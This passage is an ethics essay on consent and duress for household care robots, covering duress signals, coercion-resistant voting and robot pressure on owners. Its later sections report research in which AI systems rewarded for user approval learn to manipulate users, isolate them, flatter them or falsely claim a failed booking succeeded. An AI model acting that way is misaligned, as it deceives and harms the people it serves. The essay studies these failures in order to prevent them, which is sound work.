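The consequences of a mistake still matter on Bolinger's account. When they are serious and would fall mostly on the person giving consent, the other party has to look for a more reliable signal if one is easily available. Someone who thinks a friendly companion is flirting should ask, because asking is easy and a wrong guess could do serious harm. This resembles the threshold rule, but Bolinger thinks that someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken guess still wrongs the other person. In her example, a doctor operates because a nurse mistakenly says he saw the patient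 sign the consent form. The doctor is blameless but has wronged the patient and owes compensation.

Bolinger discusses coercion only briefly, and only where the person who receives the consent makes the threat. The victim's yes is invalid because the person making the threat knows he forced it, and because she could not have refused without too great a sacrifice. The second reason seems to apply equally when Ada's nephew makes the threat and the robot has no information about it. If so, Ada should not have to bear the loss from the robot's mistake. A manufacturer that sets the threshold at 0.9 should expect some mistakes and be ready to compensate the owners.

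This answers the objection reasonably well for money, which a company can pay back. It is less convincing for sex or an irreversible operation, where compensation repairs very little. For such acts, a robot's designer has good reason to forbid the robot from ever acting on inferred consent.

### Five responses and their costs

The simplest response is usually to ask Ada in private. The robot could wait until her nephew goes out to the car, or show the question on a small screen that only she can see. It should ask an open question, such as "What would you like me to do about the card?", and should never ask whether he has threatened her where he can hear.

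The robot can learn more from Ada's answer if she feels safe giving it. Suppose she would repeat her yes in private 95% of the time if it was valid and 20% of the time if it wasn't. A second yes would then raise the probability of valid consent from 0.72 to 0.92, just above the threshold. If fear of what her nephew might do that evening made her repeat an invalid yes 60% of the time, the probability would rise only to 0.80.

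Doctors and nurses have long asked patients sensitive questions in private. The World Health Organization's 2013 guidelines made a private setting one of the minimum conditions for asking women about partner violence. England goes further for living organ donors by requiring an independent assessor to interview the donor and recipient separately as well as together, and to report any sign of duress. The separate interview gives a woman whose family is pressing her to donate a kidney at least one chance to say so.

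In 2015, Lorna O'Doherty and colleagues reviewed 13 trials of screening for partner violence, covering almost 15,000 women. Clinics that screened women identified more victims, but the review found no good evidence that the women suffered less violence afterwards. The trials tested routine questions about abuse, and did not compare what women say alone with what they say beside a partner. Still, the result suggests that a robot will achieve little by learning about a threat unless it can do something useful with what it learns.

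A delay gives Ada time to speak after her nephew has left, and gives others time to check. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they reasonably suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. American brokers can hold withdrawals from the account of a customer aged 65 or over if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer. Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi studied American states that gave financial firms such powers, and found that reports of suspected financial abuse of older people fell modestly. Fewer reports may not mean less abuse. Many of the cases also involve deception, and a delay may interrupt deception more easily than it interrupts a threat from someone who lives nearby.

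A delay hurts Ada if her request is genuine, for example if her boiler has broken in January or her nephew is about to drive to the shop. It helps only if the threat weakens in the meantime, and a nephew who is coercing her can wait until the delay ends if he lives with her.

The robot can sometimes take a reversible step that gives Ada most of what she asked for. It might hand over £40 in cash, or a card with a £40 limit. If this reduced the possible harm from nine times the benefit to an amount equal to the benefit, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and the original estimate of 0.72 would be enough. But the robot has to track the total, since twenty loans of £40 add up to £800 that Ada may never get back. This response also won't work for every request, because the robot can't take back a secret it has revealed or a medicine it has injected.

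If no smaller step is enough, the robot can refuse. Ada may then miss something she wants, and if her nephew has threatened her, he may blame her for the refusal. The robot can make him less likely to blame her by giving a reason that has nothing to do with her. Transplant teams do something similar when they tell a reluctant donor's family only that she is unsuitable. The robot could say that it never releases the card after eight in the evening, but this should be true. If the robot invented the rule, it would deceive Ada as well, and her nephew might notice that it had released the card at nine the week before.

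Calling for help is the most intrusive response. It may be the only one that protects Ada, but it brings strangers into her home, may get a relative arrested and can make a dangerous person angrier. A 2003 study by Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared women killed by their partners in 11 American cities with women who had survived abuse. Women who had left a highly controlling partner after living with him were at much greater risk of being killed. The study was about partners and separation, so we can't infer from it how a nephew would react to a visit from the police. But it is a reason to let the victim decide the timing when there is time to ask her, since she usually knows the coercer best. Ada could choose in advance whom the robot should call, perhaps a neighbour or her sister before the police.

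### Signals that only the robot understands

These responses depend on the robot suspecting duress. With a duress signal, Ada could tell the robot about the threat while her nephew stood beside her. For example, she and the robot could agree beforehand that if she calls her nephew "Jonathan" instead of "Jon", she is acting under threat.

#### Panic passwords

Some burglar alarms already work this way. The owner has one code that turns off the alarm and another that appears to turn it off but also alerts the police. In *Panic Passwords* (2008), Clark and Hengartner analysed when such systems fail. They assume that the coercer knows how the system works, though not which code is which, and can watch the victim use it. He can also make her use it repeatedly and write down every code she knows, so that he can choose the order in which they are used.

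A second code that triggers a silent alarm works fairly well against a burglar who wants to avoid the alarm. If he forces the owner to enter both codes, he will trigger it. If he makes her write both down and picks one at random, he still has an even chance of alerting the police, which may deter him.

The same two codes fail at a cash machine if the thief doesn't mind an alarm and only wants usable money. Suppose the panic code makes the machine pay out marked notes. The thief can force the victim to withdraw money twice, using a different code each time. One withdrawal must produce unmarked notes, and he can identify them later at home.

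Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account for longer than the thief can safely stay whenever someone uses two different codes within a short period. The lock must not depend on which code came first. If only the panic code locked the account, the thief could threaten to hurt the victim if it locked, forcing her to use the real one. Even with the lock, a thief who picks one of two codes at random gets real money half the time, though additional panic codes would lower his chances.

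A lock doesn't help against someone who can stay, such as an employer or an intrusive partner. He can wait for the lock to end, or lock the victim out repeatedly to stop her using the account. He can also keep demanding new codes until only the real one is left. Clark and Hengartner therefore propose a password of five dictionary words, with any other five dictionary words counting as a panic password. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 10²² combinations, so the victim can invent panic passwords for as long as he keeps asking. Most typing mistakes should produce something that isn't a word, which the system would reject as an error instead of raising a false alarm. They had no data on how often this would work, and said that panic passwords needed user studies.

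Resetting a password can defeat all these schemes. If Ada could change the signal by answering a few questions, her nephew would make her answer them. Clark and Hengartner conclude that, for serious uses, people should create and reset these passwords somewhere free of coercion, such as a bank branch.

In 2010, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on emergency PINs that would let cash machine customers call the police silently. They concluded that the PINs might not prevent much crime and could sometimes put customers in greater danger.

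#### Coercion-resistant voting

Cryptographers who design internet elections have studied the problem more rigorously. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) set out to protect voters from a coercer who can tell them how to vote, order them not to vote, make them cast a random ballot, or demand the secret key they vote with. They call an election coercion-resistant if the coercer can't tell whether a voter obeyed.

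In their design, each voter receives a secret credential when she registers and attaches an encrypted copy of it to her ballot. A voter under threat gives the coercer a fake credential that looks just like the real one. The system accepts the ballot he casts with it, and she uses her real credential to vote as she wishes. When the polls close, the authorities compare the encrypted credentials with an encrypted list of genuine ones, without learning whose they are, and discard the ballots with fake credentials.

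Juels and his colleagues use a game to define security against coercion. A coin toss decides what the voter does. If it lands heads, she gives the coercer a fake key and secretly casts her own vote. If it lands tails, she gives him her real key and doesn't vote. He then guesses which happened. The election is secure if he does at most negligibly better than someone who sees only the final count.

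Even with a perfect voting system, the count can reveal how someone voted, or whether she voted at all. If the coercer knows that everyone else will vote Republican, a single Democratic vote must be hers. If he has told her not to vote and knows that the other hundred people will, a total of 101 shows that she voted. She is safe only if he is uncertain about what other people do. Juels and colleagues call this uncertainty "noise", and suggest that the authorities can add more by casting blank and invalid ballots.

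Noise would help Ada as well. Suppose her nephew thinks there is an even chance that she will use a signal, and the robot delays every request that comes with one but only 1% of the others. If the robot delays his request, he can be 99% sure that she signalled. If it instead delays every request for more than £100, he learns nothing from the delay. This rule inconveniences Ada each time, but it protects her if she ever has to signal.

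A coercer is harder to deceive about money than about a vote, though. Ballots are counted together, so the coercer never learns whether a particular one counted. Ada's nephew will find out whether the card works within minutes of taking it to a cash machine. The robot could give him a working card with a low limit, but that leaves some of her money at risk, and he may have seen her bank statement and know she has more.

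The signal also has to exist before the threat. Some voting systems let people replace a coerced vote by voting again, but this fails if the coercer watches until the polls close. Loki, a system proposed in 2024, tried to solve this without giving voters a secret in advance. Voters would mark a ballot as free by correctly listing their earlier free ones, and a coerced voter would give the coercer a false list. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) found in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* that the coercer could often work out the right list by trying possibilities, because voting patterns are predictable.

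They also proved that in a large class of voting systems, including all the well-known designs, voters cannot resist coercion at the last minute unless they already share a secret with the authorities. The proof is about elections, but Ada's case illustrates the reason. If her nephew knows everything that she and the robot know about each other, he can make her say anything she would say freely. Ada and the robot should agree on the signal soon after the robot arrives, when she is alone.

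#### Whether people can use them

Fake credentials are easier to understand than to use. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock election in a Boston park with 150 passers-by aged 19 to 83. Of the 120 who were shown fake credentials, 96% understood their purpose. Of the 92 who made at least one, 9 failed to vote with their real credential when asked to. One had thrown it away by mistake. The other eight had marked their credentials clearly, and the researchers couldn't tell why they chose the wrong one, though some may have regarded the researcher as a possible coercer.

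An earlier study by Neto and colleagues, which Merino and colleagues summarise, tested three versions of the idea on 80 people at a university. Everyone succeeded with two of the versions, and 85% succeeded with the third, which required them to set a password themselves.

Nobody in the Boston study was under threat, and the session lasted about half an hour. The study therefore can't show whether people would remember which credential was real after a year, let alone with someone shouting at them. If Ada mixed up her credentials, she could send the police to her door while her nephew was fixing the sink, or give him the card when she thought she had called for help.

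#### Someone who lives with the victim

Duress signals work least well against the people most likely to coerce someone. In the Boston study, 26% of participants said they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote-buying, and they named family members more often than employers, party workers or authority figures. Several described spouses who supervised their voting.

Juels and his colleagues assume that the coercer does not watch the voter all the time, but a relative at home may come close. He can keep her phone until an election closes, or hear how she normally speaks to the robot. If Ada says "Jon" every day and "Jonathan" only when he is threatening her, he will soon notice. If the robot sends for help after she uses the signal, he will remember what she said. He may also have set up the robot himself and chosen the signal.

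*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, notes that technical measures alone can hardly prevent coercion because so much of it happens outside the system. If Ada's nephew suspects that she has a secret signal, he may punish her without proof, either for having one or whenever anything goes wrong with the card, and no password can prevent that.

Ada may be safer if she gives up some of her power to comply. The voting system in the Boston study has an optional feature for people who can't hide a credential from a coercer. They leave the registration office with only fake ones and let a representative, such as a political party, cast their real vote. Ada could similarly ask her bank to require her sister's approval for any payment over £200. If her nephew demanded more, she could truthfully say she can't give it to him, and she would have no signal to hide. But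 she would lose some control over her own money, her nephew might start threatening her sister, and her sister might turn out to be the one who exploits her.

### When caution harms Ada

A robot that notices duress can still make things worse by how it reacts. If it suddenly becomes formal, asks Ada to repeat herself or announces that it has found a problem, her nephew may conclude that she gave him away and hurt her after everyone else has left. The robot should keep any outward change small and, if possible, act as it would on an ordinary day. Demski's robot sometimes fails to act and gives no reason. If it did so often enough for other reasons, failing to act when Ada is under duress would be less likely to alert her nephew.

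The robot may also take away Ada's least bad option. If she decides to give up £300 rather than risk her wrist, her choice still has some moral force even though it gives her nephew no permission, and the robot should usually follow it if it can't protect her. If the robot blocks the card as soon as her nephew leaves, he will find out at the cash machine round the corner and be back in ten minutes. It should wait to block the card until Ada is somewhere safe or help has arrived, even though he may withdraw some money in the meantime, and then help her try to recover what he took.

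The most common mistake will probably be refusing someone who consented freely, because most alarms about duress will be false. Older and disabled people will be most affected if the robot treats age or disability as a warning sign. A brokerage rule that starts at 65 can delay a sharp retired accountant's withdrawal but allow the same request from her careless son. Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must ensure their equal right to control their own financial affairs. A robot that questions every gift from a wheelchair user would interfere with the right that the convention requires governments to protect.

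Wrong refusals also do harm beyond the money involved. Ada may want to lend her nephew the card because she is proud that he needs her help, and a robot that refuses in front of him treats her as someone who can't run her own life. If this happens often, her family may start to agree. A designer who counts only lost convenience will set b too low. If rightly handing over the card were worth three times as much to Ada as first assumed, with the same possible harm, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 9 / (3 + 9) = 0.75. The estimate of 0.72 would then be just below the threshold, and Ada's answer to a brief private question might be enough to raise it above.

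The robot can reduce these errors by basing its caution on the request and on how other people behave. It should check a transfer of £5,000 to a new account whether the owner is 30 or 80. Ada should also be able to choose her own limits when she is alone and calm. She might want a day's delay on any sum above £500 but no questions about smaller presents.

### Emergencies

Sometimes the robot has no time to ask and must rely on presumed consent, as a passer-by does when shoving a child out of the path of a car. In Sarathy and colleagues' example, the push breaks the child's arm, but the rescuer is still not liable. A robot should act on presumed consent only if serious harm is close, asking would take too long or increase the danger, and the person would very probably agree.

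If Ada's nephew is holding a knife and demanding the card, the robot should normally give it to him. She can replace the money, and he may not give her time to whisper an answer. The robot should also call for help if it can do so without him noticing. Ada would almost certainly agree to both if the robot could ask her. If he is already hitting her, concealing the call matters less, because he is hurting her anyway and the noise of help coming may make him stop.

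The robot cannot presume Ada's consent if it knows she would refuse. For example, she may have told it last month, when she was alone, never to call the police on her nephew. The robot should then try the neighbour or the sister she named. If nobody else can come in time and he might kill her, there is a strong case for calling the police anyway. The need to save her life, not presumed consent, would justify the call. The case is much weaker if he has slapped her and gone home, because the robot can then ask her what she wants.

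Her nephew can't refuse help on her behalf either. If Ada collapses and he says she hates hospitals, the robot has only his word for it, and he may have a reason to keep doctors from seeing her bruises. The robot should call an ambulance and tell the crew what he said, unless Ada herself has made a clear refusal that covers the situation.

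## When the robot itself is the source of pressure

The robot also makes requests. Suppose it asks Ada whether it may leave its bedroom camera on overnight to notice if she falls. She agrees, and the robot treats that as permission. But the robot chose when to ask, how to word the question and what to mention first, and any of those choices may have led her to agree.

### When one side can predict the answer

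In *Consent across power differentials* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar asks how you can respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a lot of control. You can manipulate, even by accident, whatever you take as a sign that you are respecting them. He gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different surroundings. By choosing the surroundings, the babysitter largely chooses what the child will say they want.

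Kumar sets malice aside. He thinks a hard problem remains even if the stronger party acts out of love, and he suspects that our intuitions come mostly from cases such as colonisation and advertising, in which the stronger party has its own agenda. His list of forms of power includes physical force, the support of others, intelligence, speed and private knowledge. A household robot too weak to lift Ada could still have a great deal of the last three.

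Suppose Ada would say yes to "Shall I watch over you at night in case you fall?" and no to "May I film you in bed?" Both questions are about the same camera. If the robot can predict both answers, it decides the outcome by choosing which question to ask. A longer and more balanced question doesn't obviously help, since the robot could predict her answer to that too.

But predicting an answer is different from choosing it. If someone else fixed the wording in advance, Ada's answer still depends on what she wants, even if the robot can predict it well. The problem arises when the robot picks a question because it expects a yes. A designer should therefore keep the robot's predictions of her answer from affecting how it asks. This is hard if the robot learns from experience, because it may come to favour wordings that got agreement before, even if nobody intended it to.

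Kumar also thinks that a single round of asking and agreeing is too simple a model of consent, because people need room to object later, change their minds and realise things they couldn't have anticipated. He suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the inequality and make decisions jointly, but he doubts that anyone can remove the inequality completely and leaves open how joint decisions would work.

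### Which pressures from a robot are duress

The entitlement standard also applies to the robot's own threats. If Ada bought the robot partly for its insulin reminders, and it says it will stop giving them unless she accepts the camera, she is under duress. She is also under duress if a software update switches off features she has paid for until she accepts new terms, even if the company doesn't call this a threat. If the company merely refuses to sell her the robot on other terms, it has made her an offer, which may still be exploitative. Berzuk et al. note that the parents of an autistic child may accept whatever terms come with a therapeutic robot because they feel the child needs it.

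Dependence on the robot is not duress in itself. Ada may need the robot's help to get out of bed, and may wrongly fear that it will help less willingly if she refuses the camera, but nobody has attached a consequence to refusing. Still, she might agree out of fear just as easily as out of willingness, so the robot learns little from her yes. Under data protection law, consent is suspect where there is a clear imbalance of power, for much the same reason. The robot could easily tell her that its help doesn't depend on her answer. If its designers know that owners have this fear and leave it uncorrected because it gets more of them to agree, they are taking advantage of the owners' dependence, which comes close to undue influence.

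Repeated requests are rarely duress either, because being asked again is usually a trivial penalty for refusing. But they make a yes much less informative. Suppose that each time the robot asks about the camera, Ada says yes with probability 0.9 if she is willing. If she is unwilling, she says yes with probability 0.05, because she is tired or not listening. Before asking, the robot puts the chance that she is willing at 50%. If she agrees the first time, that chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.

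If Ada refuses once and then agrees, the probability of those answers is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if she is willing and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if she is unwilling, so the chance that she is willing is about 65%. If she refuses twice before agreeing, it is only about 17%. A robot that forgot the refusals would put it at 95% in both cases. If the robot asked an unwilling Ada once an evening for 14 evenings, the chance that she would say yes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

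The calculation assumes that nothing has changed between requests. If Ada had fallen in the meantime, she might really have changed her mind.

Manipulation leaves Ada's options as they were, so it isn't duress, but it can still make her consent invalid. If the robot misleads her about who can see the recordings, her consent isn't informed. It is harder to judge a robot that says only true things but waits to ask until she has watched a frightening programme about people who fall and lie undiscovered for days. People disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A designer could ask whether Ada would object if she knew why the robot chose that moment, and if she would, the robot should ask at another time.

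### Do people comply with robots against their will?

People give in to robots, though somewhat less often than to other people. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* summarises an experiment that Konrad Maj and three colleagues published in 2025. They randomly assigned volunteers to work under either a human experimenter or Pepper, a humanoid robot. The volunteers had to change computer file extensions, one after another. If someone showed reluctance, for instance by pausing for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to go on.

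The researchers put obedience at 63% under the robot and 75% under the human. People also worked more slowly for the robot, averaging 82 seconds per file instead of 23, and changed 224 files instead of 355. The volunteers had come to a laboratory expecting instructions, which makes obedience more likely than it would be at home. Still, the robot spoke up when people seemed unwilling, so their continued work was partly a result of its pressure and would have been weak evidence of consent.

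A robot can get people to do things without having a face or a voice. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) told 44 students that an experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credit. A small table on wheels then rolled in, carrying a tablet that displayed an invitation to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire. They could stop after every 25 questions. Thirty-two of the students picked up the tablet. Those approached by a 95 cm table answered 133 questions on average, and those approached by a 132 cm table answered 81.

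That difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the study did not compare the robot with a human making the same request. The interviews afterwards are more informative. The students said they had wanted to help or were curious, and did not attribute their decision to anything about the robot. If its height did matter, they were unaware of it. A manufacturer could then get more people to agree by redesigning the casing, and owners would not complain because they would not notice the effect.

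#### Earlier experiments

Older studies found a wider gap between robots and people. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had either a human or Nao, a small, childlike robot, direct volunteers to rename files. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 46% kept going for the robot for 80 minutes even after indicating they wanted to quit, while 86% obeyed a human in a lab coat. In *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues again found that about half of participants carried on for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's body and apparent independence made no detectable difference.

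Some of these people did not respect the robot. Berzuk and his co-authors report that many thought it was broken, and that some obeyed because they believed it couldn't respond to anything unexpected. They gave in because arguing seemed pointless. Ada might likewise accept the camera because she has found that the robot doesn't understand "maybe later".

Others may have complied to escape an awkward moment. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 people to work with a robot and then switch it off. The robot then asked them not to, and 33% left it on. Those who reported discomfort and tension were more likely to do as it asked. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason for a robot not to treat compliance as evidence of willingness.

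The most extreme test used a mild version of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority tells people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, found that people obeyed a robot and a professor at very high rates, with no difference between the two. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them* explains that nobody received a shock and that ethical limits now stop such studies at the tenth button, marked 150 volts. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

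Making a robot less commanding may not make it less influential. University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes a 2021 experiment with 32 volunteers, in which the robot Pepper persuaded them more when the researchers did not present it as the one in charge. Other studies found the opposite, and *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) calls the evidence on robot authority mixed.

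All of these were single encounters with strangers. Ada lives with her robot, which could try hundreds of approaches on her and remember which ones worked.

### Whether information is enough

Berzuk and his co-authors argue that telling people what a robot is and how it may affect them will often fail to relieve the pressure it puts on them. Social robots work by getting people to respond as they would to a living thing, and some of these responses appear very early in life or with very little prompting. Infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults attribute feelings to a stick that moves by itself. The responses persist even when people know the truth, just as people grow attached to film characters they know are invented. Informed consent requires people to use what they know in deciding, so giving them the facts may not be enough.

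In one cited study, a robot got passers-by to help it for nearly 30% longer by matching its script to their cultural background. That shows influence, but not that a good explanation would have failed to counter it. The obedience experiments are more relevant, since the participants knew they could quit at any time and about half carried on anyway. Telling students that they could refuse to hand over their phones also had little effect when a human asked. The argument that explanation would fail to counter a robot's influence is therefore plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly by explaining a robot's social tricks to some people and not to others.

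The paper recommends that a robot's appearance match its abilities as closely as possible. A robot that closes its painted eyes while filming through another camera gives Ada a false reason to relax. Above all, the paper recommends that designers avoid influencing people's decisions about whether to interact with the robot. It compares the manufacturer to a bar, which under Canadian law must look after drunk customers because it profits from their drinking. On that view, a company that profits when Ada lowers her guard has a duty to protect her and can't rely on her to resist.

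In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), the legal scholar Mona Naomi Lintvedt doubts that consent is the right concept. She argues that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or even impossible to obtain, because people can't readily understand a robot's intentions and capabilities. She also criticises robotics researchers for using "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and for thinking mainly of personal data, although robots intrude on physical privacy too. She thinks that in many situations people can give only a simple yes or no, which falls short of informed and free consent.

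Her strongest doubts are about consent to the robot as a whole. Ada can understand what it means to hand over a card without knowing how the robot works, just as patients can consent to operations they couldn't explain in detail. But if the robot asks to learn from everything she does, she can't foresee what it will infer or how it will use that to influence her. For permissions like that, regulators could set limits that owners can't waive.

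### How a system learns to shape what people want

A company might reasonably want a robot whose suggestions people accept, and so reward it during training each time an owner agrees. The robot can earn that reward by making better suggestions, but also by changing the owner so that they agree more often.

Suppose the robot makes ten requests a day and Ada agrees to five. If it also spends the first ten days remarking that her sister sounds tired of her calls, Ada gets irritated and agrees to only four requests a day. After that, she phones her sister less, relies on the robot more, and agrees to eight a day. Over 30 days, the honest approach gets 30 × 5 = 150 agreements and the isolating one gets 10 × 4 + 20 × 8 = 200, so a robot rewarded for each agreement does better by isolating her, even if nobody told it to.

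Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this kind of incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Standard models of decision-making represent what a person wants as one fixed reward function. Carroll and his colleagues let that function change in response to what the AI does, and showed that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want.

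A shorter planning horizon can partly help. Over ten days, isolating Ada from her sister earns the robot 40 and honesty earns it 50, so a robot that planned only ten days ahead would not isolate her. But it could still influence her within a single conversation, and it would be worse at useful long-term tasks such as helping her recover from an injury.

Changing the goal is difficult too, because the designer must decide which of Ada's preferences count. If the robot serves whatever she wants at each moment, or in the end, it can gain by making her easier to please. If it serves only what she wanted when it arrived, it may hold her back when she develops a new interest. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals and found that each either risked unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. They concluded there may be no straightforward solution.

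Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users in a follow-up, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Some models learned to encourage harmful habits in therapy-like conversations, or to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation, a model could learn to identify them and manipulate only them. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

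Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, but a milder version of the problem has since appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

### Does requiring consent prevent this?

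Demski thought that a robot bound by informed consent would be less prone to manipulate preferences than one that simply maximises what people value. Manipulation usually involves fooling someone, and a person the robot has fooled doesn't understand what it is doing. He was much less worried about an AI changing people's values if they knowingly agreed to it, though he still wanted to be sure that the AI would not pressure them into agreeing.

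This works well against lies but less well against the isolating robot, which might say only true things about Ada's sister. By the end, Ada wants the robot's help and understands what each task involves, so every later yes satisfies Demski's rough definition. The requirement prevents this only if the robot applies it to how it talks to her as well as to the tasks. Making Ada lonelier is a consequence of the robot's plan that she never agreed to, so the robot shouldn't do it.

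Demski seems to have had something like this in mind, since his robot avoids the owner's private life when they discuss chores. But he added that the instruction booklet could warn owners that the robot may gently steer them towards greater openness, which would make the steering an expected consequence and so part of what they consent to. This is too permissive, because if a line in a booklet can authorise the robot to draw secrets out of Ada, another could authorise it to make her more agreeable.

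An important advantage of his design, though, is that the robot does nothing until it has consent and gets no reward for obtaining consent. A robot that is indifferent to Ada's answer has no reason to influence it. Keeping the robot indifferent is difficult, because a robot that wants to help can do so only if she agrees, which gives it some motive to get her agreement. Its maker has a stronger motive, because people don't buy robots that sit idle.

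The setup also puts mild pressure on the owner. Ada has paid for a robot that does little until she agrees to discuss her commands, so she will probably say whatever gets it working. The request is harmless, but a company could use the same arrangement to ask for much more.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to make sure that a person who refuses something loses only the help that depends on it. If Ada refuses the camera, the robot should tell her that it can't watch for falls at night without it, but it should go on helping her out of bed in the same tone of voice as before. It should also accept a no the first time, unlike the laboratory robots, which kept urging people who were reluctant. This won't remove all the pressure, because people find it awkward to refuse even when they know they can.

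Withdrawing consent should be at least as easy as giving it. If Ada can turn the camera on with one word, she should be able to turn it off the same way. Berzuk et al. describe a robot that can hand something to a person but can't take it back, so the person has to keep it. Being able to withdraw also gives Ada room to reconsider, which Kumar wanted. But withdrawing doesn't erase what the robot has already learned about her, and she won't withdraw if the robot has made her want the camera on.

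A limit on repeated requests would prevent the fortnight of nightly questions. After a refusal, the robot could wait until Ada raises the subject or something relevant changes, such as a fall. It should also record her refusals and take them into account when interpreting a later yes. A company could evade the limit by treating each new wording as a new request, or by asking first for the hallway camera, then the landing and then the bedroom. The limit should therefore apply to what the robot is trying to get permission to do, regardless of wording.

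The company could also have someone else ask. A nurse, or a separate program with fixed wording and no reward for agreement, has less reason to seek a yes. This is the most direct answer to Kumar's problem, because the party that benefits no longer chooses the question. But the robot must not decide when the nurse calls, or it could still pick the moment when Ada is most agreeable. It may also have spent months shaping her views before anyone else asks. A program from the same manufacturer might share the robot's incentives. Using a separate party is also slow and expensive, so it makes sense only for serious or lasting permissions.

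#### Testing whether the yes depends on the pressure

A manufacturer can check for pressure by making refusal easier for some owners and seeing whether fewer of them agree. Suppose 90% of owners accept the night camera when the robot asks in its usual way. In a randomly chosen group, the robot adds that many people say no and that it won't ask again, and only 60% accept. Then about a third of the original agreements (30 out of 90) depended on how hard it was to refuse. The manufacturer can't tell which owners these were, so it should repeat the request, with the added wording, to everyone who accepted the usual version.

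With 100 owners in each group, so large a gap would very rarely occur by chance. One household could never supply enough requests, so the company or a regulator has to run the test across many homes. The added sentence must also be neutral. If the robot says many people refuse, some owners may refuse in order to fit in, and the test would overstate the original pressure.

An average agreement rate can hide manipulation that affects only a few owners. If the robot manipulates 2% of owners, and making refusal easier cuts their agreement from 90% to 30%, the overall rate falls by only 1.2 percentage points. The auditor should look separately at people who live alone, depend heavily on the robot or agree to nearly everything.

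Even if the auditor finds no gap, the robot may still be at fault. If months with the robot have made Ada afraid of the dark, she may still want the camera when refusing is easy. To detect this, the auditor could compare owners whose robots learn from their answers with owners whose robots don't, and check whether the two groups' answers diverge over a year. The company must also not train the robot on the results. The size of the gap is another indicator of respect for people's wishes, and a robot rewarded for keeping it small could learn to make owners agree however easy it is to refuse.
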